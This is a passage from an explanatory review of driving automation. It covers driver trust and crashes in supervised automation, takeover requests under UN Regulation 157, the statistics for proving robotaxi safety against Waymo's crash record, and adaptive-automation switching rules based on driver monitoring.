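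Experiencing an earlier error did not protect drivers either. Fifteen minutes into the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 participants let it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust by then, or that learning about one kind of error does not prepare them for another. The drift may also have led drivers to expect the car to correct itself, because it eventually steered back when they did nothing.

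The test track probably affected the results. Participants knew they were in a study, two test leaders rode with them and there was no other traffic. Some who crashed said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and a driver on a public road would have more reason to act. On the other hand, few owners receive classroom training and then drive under observation. The study shows that some drivers fail to intervene even when they are awake, watching and informed, but because of these differences, the 28% figure is not an estimate of how often owners would crash.

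### Why watching the road was not enough

In interviews, the drivers who crashed generally said they had thought the car would deal with the obstacle. Some waited to see whether it would and ran out of time. Others never realised that they had to do anything. One told the researchers, "I trusted the car." Victor and colleagues compare this to two players each leaving a ball for the other to catch.

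In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the 76 drivers to time their reactions. They found that drivers coming over a crest could first see the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it. The lead car then hid it until the lead car swerved. Most drivers looked surprised seven or eight seconds before reaching the obstacle, well before the swerve, so they had probably noticed that something was wrong. But of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel and about half never began to steer.

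Trust separated the drivers who crashed from those who didn't much better than gaze or hand position did. After the event, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues put 46 drivers in a high-trust group and 26 in a low-trust group, leaving out four in the middle. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group. The two groups looked surprised at about the same time, but the typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to 21 and 37 metres.

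Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay using predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register and acts when the prediction is wrong. An obstacle ahead appears to grow as the car approaches. A driver in manual control treats fast growth as an error to correct by braking or steering. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to grow for a while and then stop growing, so its growth does not seem wrong until much later. This would account for drivers who stared at the obstacle and did nothing. But it cannot fully explain how drivers responded, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the crash.

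Drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just driven into a dummy car may report high trust to explain why. More convincing evidence comes from what drivers did before they saw the obstacle. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Drivers who later crashed were more likely to have paid little attention to the road, kept their gaze fixed on its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these signs identified the drivers who crashed very well, but the team developed it on the same 54 people, so it may do less well with new ones. Gaze across half an hour of driving therefore helped predict who would crash, even though gaze in the last few seconds did not reveal who would act.

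Holding the wheel may matter more for other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them then corrected an unannounced lane drift. A driver holding the wheel can feel the car steer wrongly, but has no such cue when the car fails to detect an obstacle straight ahead.

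### The same obstacle after a takeover request

The Volvo drivers had to detect the problem themselves. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, examined what happens when the car prompts drivers to take over. In one experiment, participants again followed a lead car on a test track for 30 minutes and met an obstacle when that car swerved. This time they used simulated conditional automation, which did not require them to watch the road. The car issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle. A comparison group used adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver.

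Nobody crashed in any of the three conditions. Drivers who received the early request braked soonest, some before they could see the obstacle. Those who received the late request responded slightly later than the cruise-control group. The cruise-control result matters because Victor and colleagues had no comparison group of drivers who steered for themselves. It suggests that an attentive driver can avoid this obstacle, and that the 21 crashes did not happen simply because the test was impossible.

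In another of the experiments, 17 people drove through a simulated road-works zone three times: after manual driving, after about 4.5 minutes of automation and after about 14 minutes of automation. The takeover request came five or six seconds before the lead car moved aside to reveal the cones. No one hit a cone, and people drove about as well after automation as after manual driving. The only visible problem caused by the longer automated period was that four drivers needed a second attempt to switch the automation off.

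The timing of the takeover request probably explains much of the difference from earlier simulator studies, in which drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved much harder than manual drivers. In those studies, the request usually came when the hazard appeared. The driver had to put down a task, look up and take the wheel during the emergency, while a manual driver was ready from the start. Pipkorn's drivers had at least five seconds to get ready before the hazard appeared. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to lost awareness may therefore come from the time drivers need to get into position.

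A takeover request does not guarantee that the driver is aware of the road. Pipkorn also tested 30 people on public roads, with a hidden driver in the back seat simulating the automation. All of them switched the automation off within 10 seconds of each request. But most looked first at the instrument display, where the request appeared, and a few took control without having looked at the road ahead. They did not watch the road as much as in normal manual driving until 15 seconds after the request.

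### Rare failures or unannounced ones?

The conditional automation in Pipkorn's experiments did more of the driving than the supervised automation, and drivers were free to ignore the road. They still dealt with the obstacle better than drivers using supervised automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Pipkorn could not confirm the pattern Onnasch and colleagues found, and argues that it does not apply when the systems also differ in whether they notify the driver in time. A clear request to take over removes the doubt that led to the crashes in the earlier experiments, because a driver who has just switched the automation off does not expect it to brake.

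The two sets of experiments differ in more than the request. Drivers of the conditional automation also had more time, received different instructions, and had to press and hold two buttons to take control. Pipkorn's comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed. Participants in both sets of experiments were Volvo employees.

Two simulator studies suggest that the rarity of failures is not the main problem, because drivers who met them often were still poor at catching them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 48 people drove through a simulated town by day and after dark, both manually and with hands-off supervised automation. They met an actual or potential hazard about once a minute, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, and the researchers had told them that the automation could not detect hazards. Drivers reacted later under automation, even though they looked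 at the hazards equally early in both modes, with one exception that Lee and colleagues think may be a chance result.

| Hazard | First reaction, manual | First reaction, automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

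The times are measured from the moment the potential hazard became an actual one. At 30 mph, a car travels roughly 9 to 14 metres during the delays. Drivers using automation were also less likely to react to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb, which a cautious driver would slow down for. Lee and colleagues suggest that, as in the Volvo experiments, drivers may have half-expected the car to respond despite what they had been told. Part of the delay may also be the time needed to reach for the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

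Each drive lasted only about nine minutes and hazards kept appearing, so long experience of flawless automation cannot explain these delays. Supervising seems to slow people down even when they have good reason to expect to intervene, which suggests that the delays come more from the degree of automation than from its reliability.

Frequent failures do not make drivers notice every kind of failure, either. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, in which drivers needed to intervene about every three minutes. Participants reacted quickly to obvious hazards, such as a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, whether or not the automation had failed. But they often missed failures when their own car was moving slowly and there was no obvious hazard, for example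 when it slowed for a red light and the automation switched off just before the junction.

The case against reliability itself is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. None of these driving experiments compared how drivers of a car that often failed and drivers of a car that rarely failed handled the same failure. Bainbridge's argument about practice is plausible, and the Volvo drivers' comments show that half an hour of smooth driving builds trust that classroom warnings do not undo. But making a car fail more often would be a poor remedy, because the number of crashes depends on how often the automation fails as well as on how well drivers respond. A more reliable car can be safer overall even if its driver is a worse backup.

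The claim that leaving detection to the driver is dangerous has much better support. Takeover requests solve that problem only for situations the car can recognise. To warn the Volvo drivers nine seconds ahead, a car would have had to recognise a rubbish bag on the road from about 170 metres away, within about two seconds of the bag coming into view. As engineers fix the failures they know about, a growing share of the remaining failures may be ones the car cannot detect, so the driver would get no takeover request.

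Pipkorn concludes that until cars can give drivers enough notice, carmakers should offer nothing more advanced than supervised automation, in which the driver remains fully responsible. But more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers crashed while using supervised automation. Victor and colleagues accept it only if drivers unmistakably understand that they are in charge and share control throughout, and their own instructions and reminders did not achieve that for everyone. Their alternative is automation that does not rely on the driver at all.

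## How reliable must a car be before it needs no backup driver?

A car needs no backup driver if it can deal with its own failures, and if those it cannot deal with cause fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. One fleet of driverless taxis now meets that standard for injury crashes on the city streets where it operates, but it has not driven far enough to show the same for deaths. Privately owned cars are further behind. In 2026, Mercedes and BMW stopped offering conditional automation on their flagship models.

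### How a car can be its own backup

When supervised automation fails, it can switch off, because the driver is supposed to be watching. But a car whose driver is reading must keep steering and braking after a part breaks. Engineers make this possible with redundancy, fitting a second part that can do the job of the first, such as a second steering motor with its own power supply.

Redundancy works very well when the two parts fail independently. If each of two steering motors fails once in 100,000 hours of driving, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But some faults can disable both motors, perhaps because water gets into a shared housing. If 1% of failures do this, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Similarly, two computers running the same program will produce the same error. Low sun can dazzle two cameras at once, so a radar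 is often a better backup for a camera than a second camera.

The car also has to detect that something has broken. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets rules for one kind of conditional automation, requires the system to continuously check for faults and monitor its sensors' current range. A self-check can find a failed radar fairly easily, but it is much less likely to find a misinterpretation by working equipment, as with the car that followed the wrong line at the road works.

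Engineers can avoid many such errors by limiting where the system operates. Regulation 157 allows it only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. However, a system that works only in traffic jams has to hand control back to the driver each time the jam clears. Tight limits therefore reduce unexpected failures but add routine handovers. Even a Level 4 car that drives itself only on motorways needs a driver at the exit, though it can park and wait if nobody responds.

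### Takeover requests under UN Regulation 157

Finally, a car that acts as its own backup must be able to stop safely without help, which is known in Regulation 157 as a minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulation covers cars that keep their lane and speed for long periods without driver input. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The maximum speed it allows has since risen from 60 to 130 km/h.

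If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must go through these steps:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving and shuts off entertainment on its built-in screens |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger |
| 10 s at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to brake, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Turns the automation off and stays put until someone drives it away |

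The car must stop in the safest place it can reach. This could be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, but otherwise it is usually the lane the car is already in, which is hardly safe on a busy motorway. The rule about screens also does not cover a phone or tablet in the driver's hands, although holding one delays a takeover by more than a second.

For planned events, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and then another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least 524 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, 201 metres is enough.

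A car can't give that much notice of a load falling off a lorry. It has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and if a collision is imminent, it must respond by itself, with full braking if necessary. The regulation therefore relies on the driver less than the definition of Level 3 suggests. In most cases, if the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car should stop without crashing. The main exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of braking or electrical power. The car may then begin stopping immediately, but it might no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

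The regulation also requires the car to check that its driver could take over. It must find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it finds fewer, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request at most 15 seconds later. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep or left the seat, but they reveal little about whether a driver absorbed in a film could make sense of the traffic.

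### Silent failures at Level 3

Each of these steps begins with the car detecting a problem. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise all situations in which it must return control, but no rule can guarantee that it will. The rate of silent failures is the rate at which the car meets situations it cannot handle, multiplied by the share it does not recognise in time.

Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle every 1,000 km and recognises 99.9% of them. It then has one silent failure every million kilometres. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, estimates that human drivers on city streets in its areas have 1.61 crashes serious enough to set off an airbag per million miles, or about one per million kilometres. If every silent failure led to a crash like that, the car would be no safer than a human driver. Many silent failures would do no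 harm, because the road happens to be clear. But a carmaker still has to improve recognition as well as driving, because halving the number of difficult situations does not reduce silent failures if the car also fails to recognise twice the share of them.

The same silent failure is more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2. Most of the Volvo drivers who were supervising their cars eventually steered around the obstacle, but a Level 3 driver who is allowed to read would probably never see it.

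Operators may get little warning of a failure even when the machine has detected it. Martens and van den Beukel describe a ship whose navigation system signaled a change of mode only with two small letters on a display. The crew relied on their instruments instead of looking outside, and they discovered how far off course they were too late to avoid running aground, which caused two million dollars in damage.

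### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

In 2016, the human factors researchers Bobbie Seppelt and Trent Victor considered two ways of dealing with these problems. Carmakers could keep Levels 2 and 3 and give drivers the best feedback and monitoring they could design, or they could drop Level 3 and offer only what Seppelt and Victor called shared and delegated driving.

In shared driving, which corresponds to supervised automation, the driver is in charge and the automation helps, much as an employee helps a manager. In delegated driving, which corresponds to Level 4 and above, the car is responsible and never relies on a person to take over. Under this proposal, carmakers would stay with shared driving until they could build cars capable of delegated driving. Designers of those cars could not count on a driver, so they would have to build in more redundancy and meet stricter engineering standards.

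Seppelt and Victor thought Level 3 combined the weaknesses of both, because it lets drivers stop watching the road but still depends on them to take over. They argued that the disturbance around a takeover starts before the request, as conditions push the automation towards its limits, and continues until the driver has steadied the car, so it could last for minutes. They considered silent failures plainly incompatible with Level 3. They also didn't think shared control, where driver and car steer together, could fix the problem, because drivers would have to watch the road, which would make the car Level 2.

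Level 3 may be safer than the supervised automation that the proposal leaves people with until Level 4 cars arrive. In Victor's own experiments at Volvo two years after the proposal, more than a quarter of supervising drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Level 3 does not require drivers to supervise the car. In Pipkorn's later experiment, drivers who received a takeover request at least nine seconds ahead all avoided a similar obstacle. A car that meets Regulation 157 also stops by itself if nobody responds, so it depends less on its driver than the cars Seppelt and Victor had in mind. They accepted that imperfect automation might still be safer than human drivers, and that Level 3 might be a necessary step towards Level 4.

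How reliable the car must be depends largely on its speed. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 35 metres, and surrounding traffic in a jam is also slow. At 130 km/h it needs 163 metres, and a silent failure could be fatal. Level 3 is easiest to justify in slow traffic on well-mapped motorways, but a system that works only there is of limited use to its owner.

### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew it

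German regulators approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos or play games while it was on, and Mercedes accepted full responsibility for any accident. But according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, it worked only at speeds up to 64 km/h, in motorway congestion, in good weather, in daylight and on roads with high-definition maps. It cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany, or $2,500 a year in the United States. Few owners used it much, and Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the revised EQS. The company's technology chief said that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs.

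BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its own system was ready, then shelved it before launch. By July 2026, Level 3 cars had become "very rare", according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body.

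These reasons are mainly commercial, so the withdrawals show that doing without a watchful driver is expensive, not that Level 3 handovers are unsafe. As 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) explains, a carmaker that takes responsibility from the driver has to pay for redundancy, testing of many rare situations and the legal risk. Supervised automation avoids much of that expense by leaving the driver responsible, and it works on far more roads.

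Mercedes's strategy is now close to what Seppelt and Victor proposed. The company sells supervised automation for motorways and cities, plans to skip Level 3, and expects to put Level 4 cars into production after 2030. It is testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta. Regulators are preparing for the same change. The United Nations now has a separate regulation for automated driving systems in general, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they have approval under the newer regulation.

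### How many miles would prove it?

A company that wants to remove the driver has to show that its car is reliable enough, which takes a very long time because serious crashes are rare. If a car averages r crashes per mile and the crashes are independent, the probability that it drives n miles without a crash is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when n is 3/r. A car that crashes at rate r or more therefore has at most about a 5% chance of driving 3/r miles without a crash. If a car does drive that far without one, its makers can say with about 95% confidence that its crash rate is below r.

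The table applies this rule to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the areas where it operates. The rate for deaths is a round figure close to the national average.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
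| Death | about 0.01 | 300 million |

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that cars would have to drive from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on the road. In 2016, these distances looked out of reach. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need almost 14 years to cover 300 million miles. GlobalSpec quoted Paddock, a statistician, as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that this had taken several years.

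The larger figures arise because 300 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without one. Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. A car 20% safer than human drivers should have 8 deaths in a billion miles where they would have 10, but chance could easily shift the total by 3. The difference only becomes clear at around 10 billion miles, when the car should have 80 deaths and human drivers 100.

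Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars went on sale. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Companies keep changing the software and moving into new cities, so miles driven with last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's.

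Developers have engineering evidence before the first mile, and road experience adds to it. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem on that basis wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims were still hard to prove. According to the post, how much confidence people can have after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much they could justify beforehand.

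### The record of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times the 2016 record. The company compares its cars' crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of five metropolitan areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
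|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be luck. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.03 crashes per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate. The count could be slightly low because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

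Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles up to March. The fleet was adding almost 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 300 million in late summer. As the calculation above shows, 300 million miles would be enough for a significant result only if there had been no deaths.

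IIHS reached a similar conclusion after filtering the crash reports more strictly. Companies have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so its researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

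Waymo's comparison uses crashes and human benchmarks from surface streets only, because its cars have driven too little on freeways to compare. None of its cities gets much snow, and Quartz notes that the cars keep to roads the company has already mapped. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or using a phone. They are the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes streets safer overall, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The evidence also covers only Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for its competitors because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

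Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS summary, found that driverless cars were seldom the vehicle that hit the other, so many of the 88 were probably other drivers running into a Waymo. Waymo's totals include these crashes, some of which may have happened because the car cautiously slowed or stopped where a person would have carried on.

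Cars with low crash rates can still fail silently. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company issued a software recall and said it had installed the fix on all its cars by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was supposed to be in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so the problem would not have appeared in crash statistics, even though a child crossing in front of one of those buses could have been killed.

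### Handovers to someone outside the car

A driverless taxi cannot send a takeover request to a driver, but it still has human help. In unusual or difficult situations, Waymo's cars can contact a remote agent for more information about their surroundings. Waymo says this remote help has been part of the design from the start and has helped it expand safely. An outside audit found that the arrangement follows industry best practice and that the cars still count as autonomous.

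Regulators noticed early on that asking a control centre to approve a manoeuvre resembles a handover. The European Commission (2021) circulated draft rules for driverless shuttles under which a control centre might have to approve certain manoeuvres. One reviewer asked whether takeover requests belonged in rules for such vehicles, and another suggested that the equivalent might be a request to the control centre.

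The remote agent is even further out of the loop than a passenger behind the wheel. The agent may have been dealing with another car until the request arrived, and has to work out what is happening from what the car transmits, without feeling the road or hearing the traffic directly. This works because the agent gives advice while the car keeps control. The car can slow down or wait for an answer, so a slow reply usually causes a delay instead of a crash. An agent who had to steer the car out of an emergency would face all the problems of a Level 3 driver, plus a delay in the video.

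A car that stops to wait for remote advice may block a junction or an ambulance. A power cut that darkens traffic lights across a city could lead hundreds of cars to request help at once, so the company needs enough remote agents for its busiest hour. Waymo's crash figures cover the cars and their remote agents together, so they do not show how the cars would perform without help.

Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If a robotaxi fails to detect that it must wait for a school bus, nothing prompts it to contact anyone, and nobody is behind the wheel to notice the mistake.

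## How does adaptive automation decide who drives?

Adaptive automation keeps a driver at the wheel and varies how much of the driving the car does, so it needs a rule for when to switch control. Designers can base that rule on events on the road, the driver's behaviour or physical state, a prediction, or a mixture of these. A camera can estimate where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood what is there. Because drivers are attentive most of the time, even an accurate monitor will often switch control unnecessarily.

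### From aircraft to cars

Designers have traditionally divided the work between person and machine once, before anyone uses the system. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes three ways to do this. Designers can give each task to whichever does it better, automate everything they can and leave the person the rest, or automate whatever is cheaper to automate. None of these allows for a person who gets tired or for conditions that change, so in the late 1980s and early 1990s researchers began to ask when, as well as whether, the person or the machine should do a task. William Rouse wrote about "adaptive aiding" in 1988, and Parasuraman and colleagues set out a theory of adaptive automation for aircraft in a 1992 report for a US naval research centre.

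*Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and Parasuraman, 2013) covers the origins of adaptive automation and methods for classifying an operator's state, which a system must estimate to adapt to that operator.

Some combat aircraft have a simple form of adaptive automation. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls the aircraft up. A car that brakes after its driver ignores a collision warning works the same way.

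In adaptive automation the system changes the level of control, while in adaptable automation the human does. Someone who switches on cruise control at a slip road and switches it off in town is using adaptable automation. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a simulator study, notes that drivers already adjust the level of automation whenever they turn an assistance feature on or off. They know which mode the car is in because they chose it, but an inattentive driver is less likely to notice when the mode should change.

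Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared the two approaches for NASA. In the first experiment, seventeen students kept the water in two simulated reservoirs at the right level while also watching some gauges and resetting a coloured bar. Either the student or the computer could hand the gauges over to automation. Overall performance was best when the computer switched the automation on and the student switched it off, but under that arrangement students left it on much of the time. Students also made more mode errors when the computer did the switching, responding to gauges that the automation was already handling. A mode error in a car would be letting go of the wheel while wrongly believing that lane keeping is on.

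In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the student made the switch, which reduced mode errors. A car could use this compromise whenever the driver has time to press a button.

### Five kinds of trigger

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* lists five kinds of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

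A critical event is something outside the driver that designers specify in advance. In one of Inagaki's examples, a man is driving fast on a dark night when the car warns him of an obstacle he cannot see. If he does not slow down, the car brakes. Event triggers are fairly easy to build and to explain to drivers. But they depend on an assumption about how drivers in general will cope with the event, and they don't help a driver who falls asleep on an empty road.

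Performance triggers respond to how well the driver is doing the task. Inagaki describes a car with lane-keeping support that measures the force the driver applies to the wheel. If the driver has barely steered for a while, the car hands back the steering to get them involved again. But the driver may be steering so little because they rely too much on the system or because they are drowsy, and a drowsy driver is poorly suited to take over. Performance triggers also have less to measure as the automation does more, since a driver who is not steering or braking gives few signs of how well they would do either.

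A model predicts when the driver's performance will suffer, so the car does not have to measure it during the drive. If earlier tests had shown that drivers stop checking their mirrors after about 20 minutes on a quiet motorway, the car could return the steering to the driver at that point on every trip. Montgomery notes that such switches are predictable, which helps people keep track of the mode, but less useful in an emergency.

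Physiological triggers use signals from the body, such as heart rate, sweating, eyelid closure or brain activity. NASA developed a system that adjusted the level of automation based on the electrical activity of the operator's brain. For cars, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes a Japanese government project that included estimating fatigue from the driver's voice. A car with such a system might take over lane keeping when the driver starts to sound exhausted.

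Hybrids combine several kinds of evidence. Inagaki and Itoh give the example of a driver stuck behind a slow car who keeps glancing at the mirror for a gap in the next lane. After several glances in a short time, the driver's car silently prepares its emergency brakes. It applies them only if the car in front then slows sharply. Neither the glances nor the slow car would justify braking by itself.

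Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose a more ambitious hybrid that weighs the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings continuously. They rate the driver's available resources and the car's on scales from 0 to 1, and call the shortfall on each scale a deficit. For surroundings of a given complexity, the cumulative deficit is:

cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

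Suppose the driver rates 0.7 and the car 0.6. Their deficits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the cumulative deficit is −0.3, and together they have more than enough resources to drive. If the driver becomes drowsy and drops to 0.3, the cumulative deficit rises to +0.1. Together they can no longer do the whole task, so the car should make a safety stop.

Halin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure these quantities directly and that they have not yet developed the risk model. Adding the two ratings also assumes perfect cooperation. A driver and a car could each be capable of 60% of the task, but if both are good at steering and neither is looking out for obstacles, part of the task is not covered even though the ratings add up to 120%.

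### A switching rule based on gaze

A simple gaze rule for a car that steps in when its driver is inattentive could work like this:

1. Ten times a second, record whether the driver's eyes are on the road or a mirror.
2. Calculate G, the percentage of the last 10 seconds in which they were.
3. If the driver is driving and G falls below 60%, the car tells the driver and takes over.
4. If the car is driving and G rises above 80%, the car tells the driver and returns control.
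5. Otherwise, leave control where it is.

The percentages are only illustrative, but the gap between them is essential. Suppose the rule instead had a single threshold of 70%, and a driver who was reading road signs and adjusting the heating produced these values of G, one second apart:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 74% | 68% | 72% | 66% | 71% | 75% | 69% | 73% |
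| In control, one threshold | Driver | Car | Driver | Car | Driver | Driver | Car | Driver |
| In control, two thresholds | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |

Control changes hands six times in seven seconds with one threshold, although the driver's behaviour has hardly changed, but not at all with two. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from constantly switching on and off. Montgomery warns that systems which respond to real-time measurements can cycle rapidly between modes, leaving people unsure which one is active. Montgomery's second experiment tested another remedy, in which the computer switched only if performance kept changing after crossing the threshold. This improved performance without making people rely heavily on the automation.

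The gap also makes the car slower to react. A driver who has been watching the road and then looks down at a phone reaches the 60% threshold after 4 seconds, or 111 metres at 100 km/h. The same driver would reach a 70% threshold after 3 seconds, or 83 metres. After a long look away, the driver has to watch the road for 8 seconds to get control back. That is within the 7 to 12 seconds that people needed to place the surrounding cars in the animated motorway clips.

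The same rule could also work in reverse, with the car driving and handing control back to the driver when G falls too low. The choice between these designs matters a lot, but both depend on G measuring attention well.

### What sensors can and cannot infer

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies, most of them published since 2021. Cameras were the most widely used sensors, and several camera systems scored above 95% on their own test data. They did worse in ordinary conditions, such as when the light changed, the driver turned their head or something covered part of the face. One system correctly identified the area a driver was looking at between 73.1% and 83.1% of the time, depending on the time of day and whether the driver wore glasses.

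Signals from the body are steadier but harder to collect. A system that combined brain activity, heart signals and sweating was 82% accurate on people whose data it had not been trained on, but few car owners would wear the electrodes it needs.

The published figures probably overstate how well the technology works. Only 12 of the 85 studies involved Level 3 automation directly, and most recruited young, university-educated people. Researchers also defined distraction and fatigue differently, so two systems with the same score may have been detecting different things. Accuracy can mislead when the state being detected is rare. If drivers are distracted 5% of the time, a monitor that always reports "attentive" is 95% accurate but never detects distraction. Only 24 of the studies reported sensitivity, the share of distracted moments that a monitor catches, which would reveal this problem.

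Even a perfect gaze tracker would not show whether a driver has understood the situation, which is the harder problem. The 21 Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it would have passed a gaze check. Inagaki and Itoh point out that no one can see inside a driver's mind, so a car can only guess from behaviour what the driver has understood.

Checking whether the driver has looked at the right things could improve the guess. Halin and colleagues suggest using the theory of Minimum Required Attention, under which drivers are attentive if they take in enough information for the situation, even if they are drowsy or doing something else. This is fairer than requiring drivers to look at the road for a fixed percentage of the time, since an empty motorway needs fewer glances than a busy junction. But the car can check whether a driver has looked at a hazard only if it has detected the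 hazard itself, so such a monitor would be least useful in a silent failure, when an attentive driver is most needed.

Measurements of the body can be just as hard to interpret. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers took over in a simulator because either a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed vehicle was blocking a lane. Beforehand, they did nothing, held a conversation or did a memory task. Timed from their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crash. The earlier task made no clear difference to these times, but they cannot show whether a task delayed the first input.

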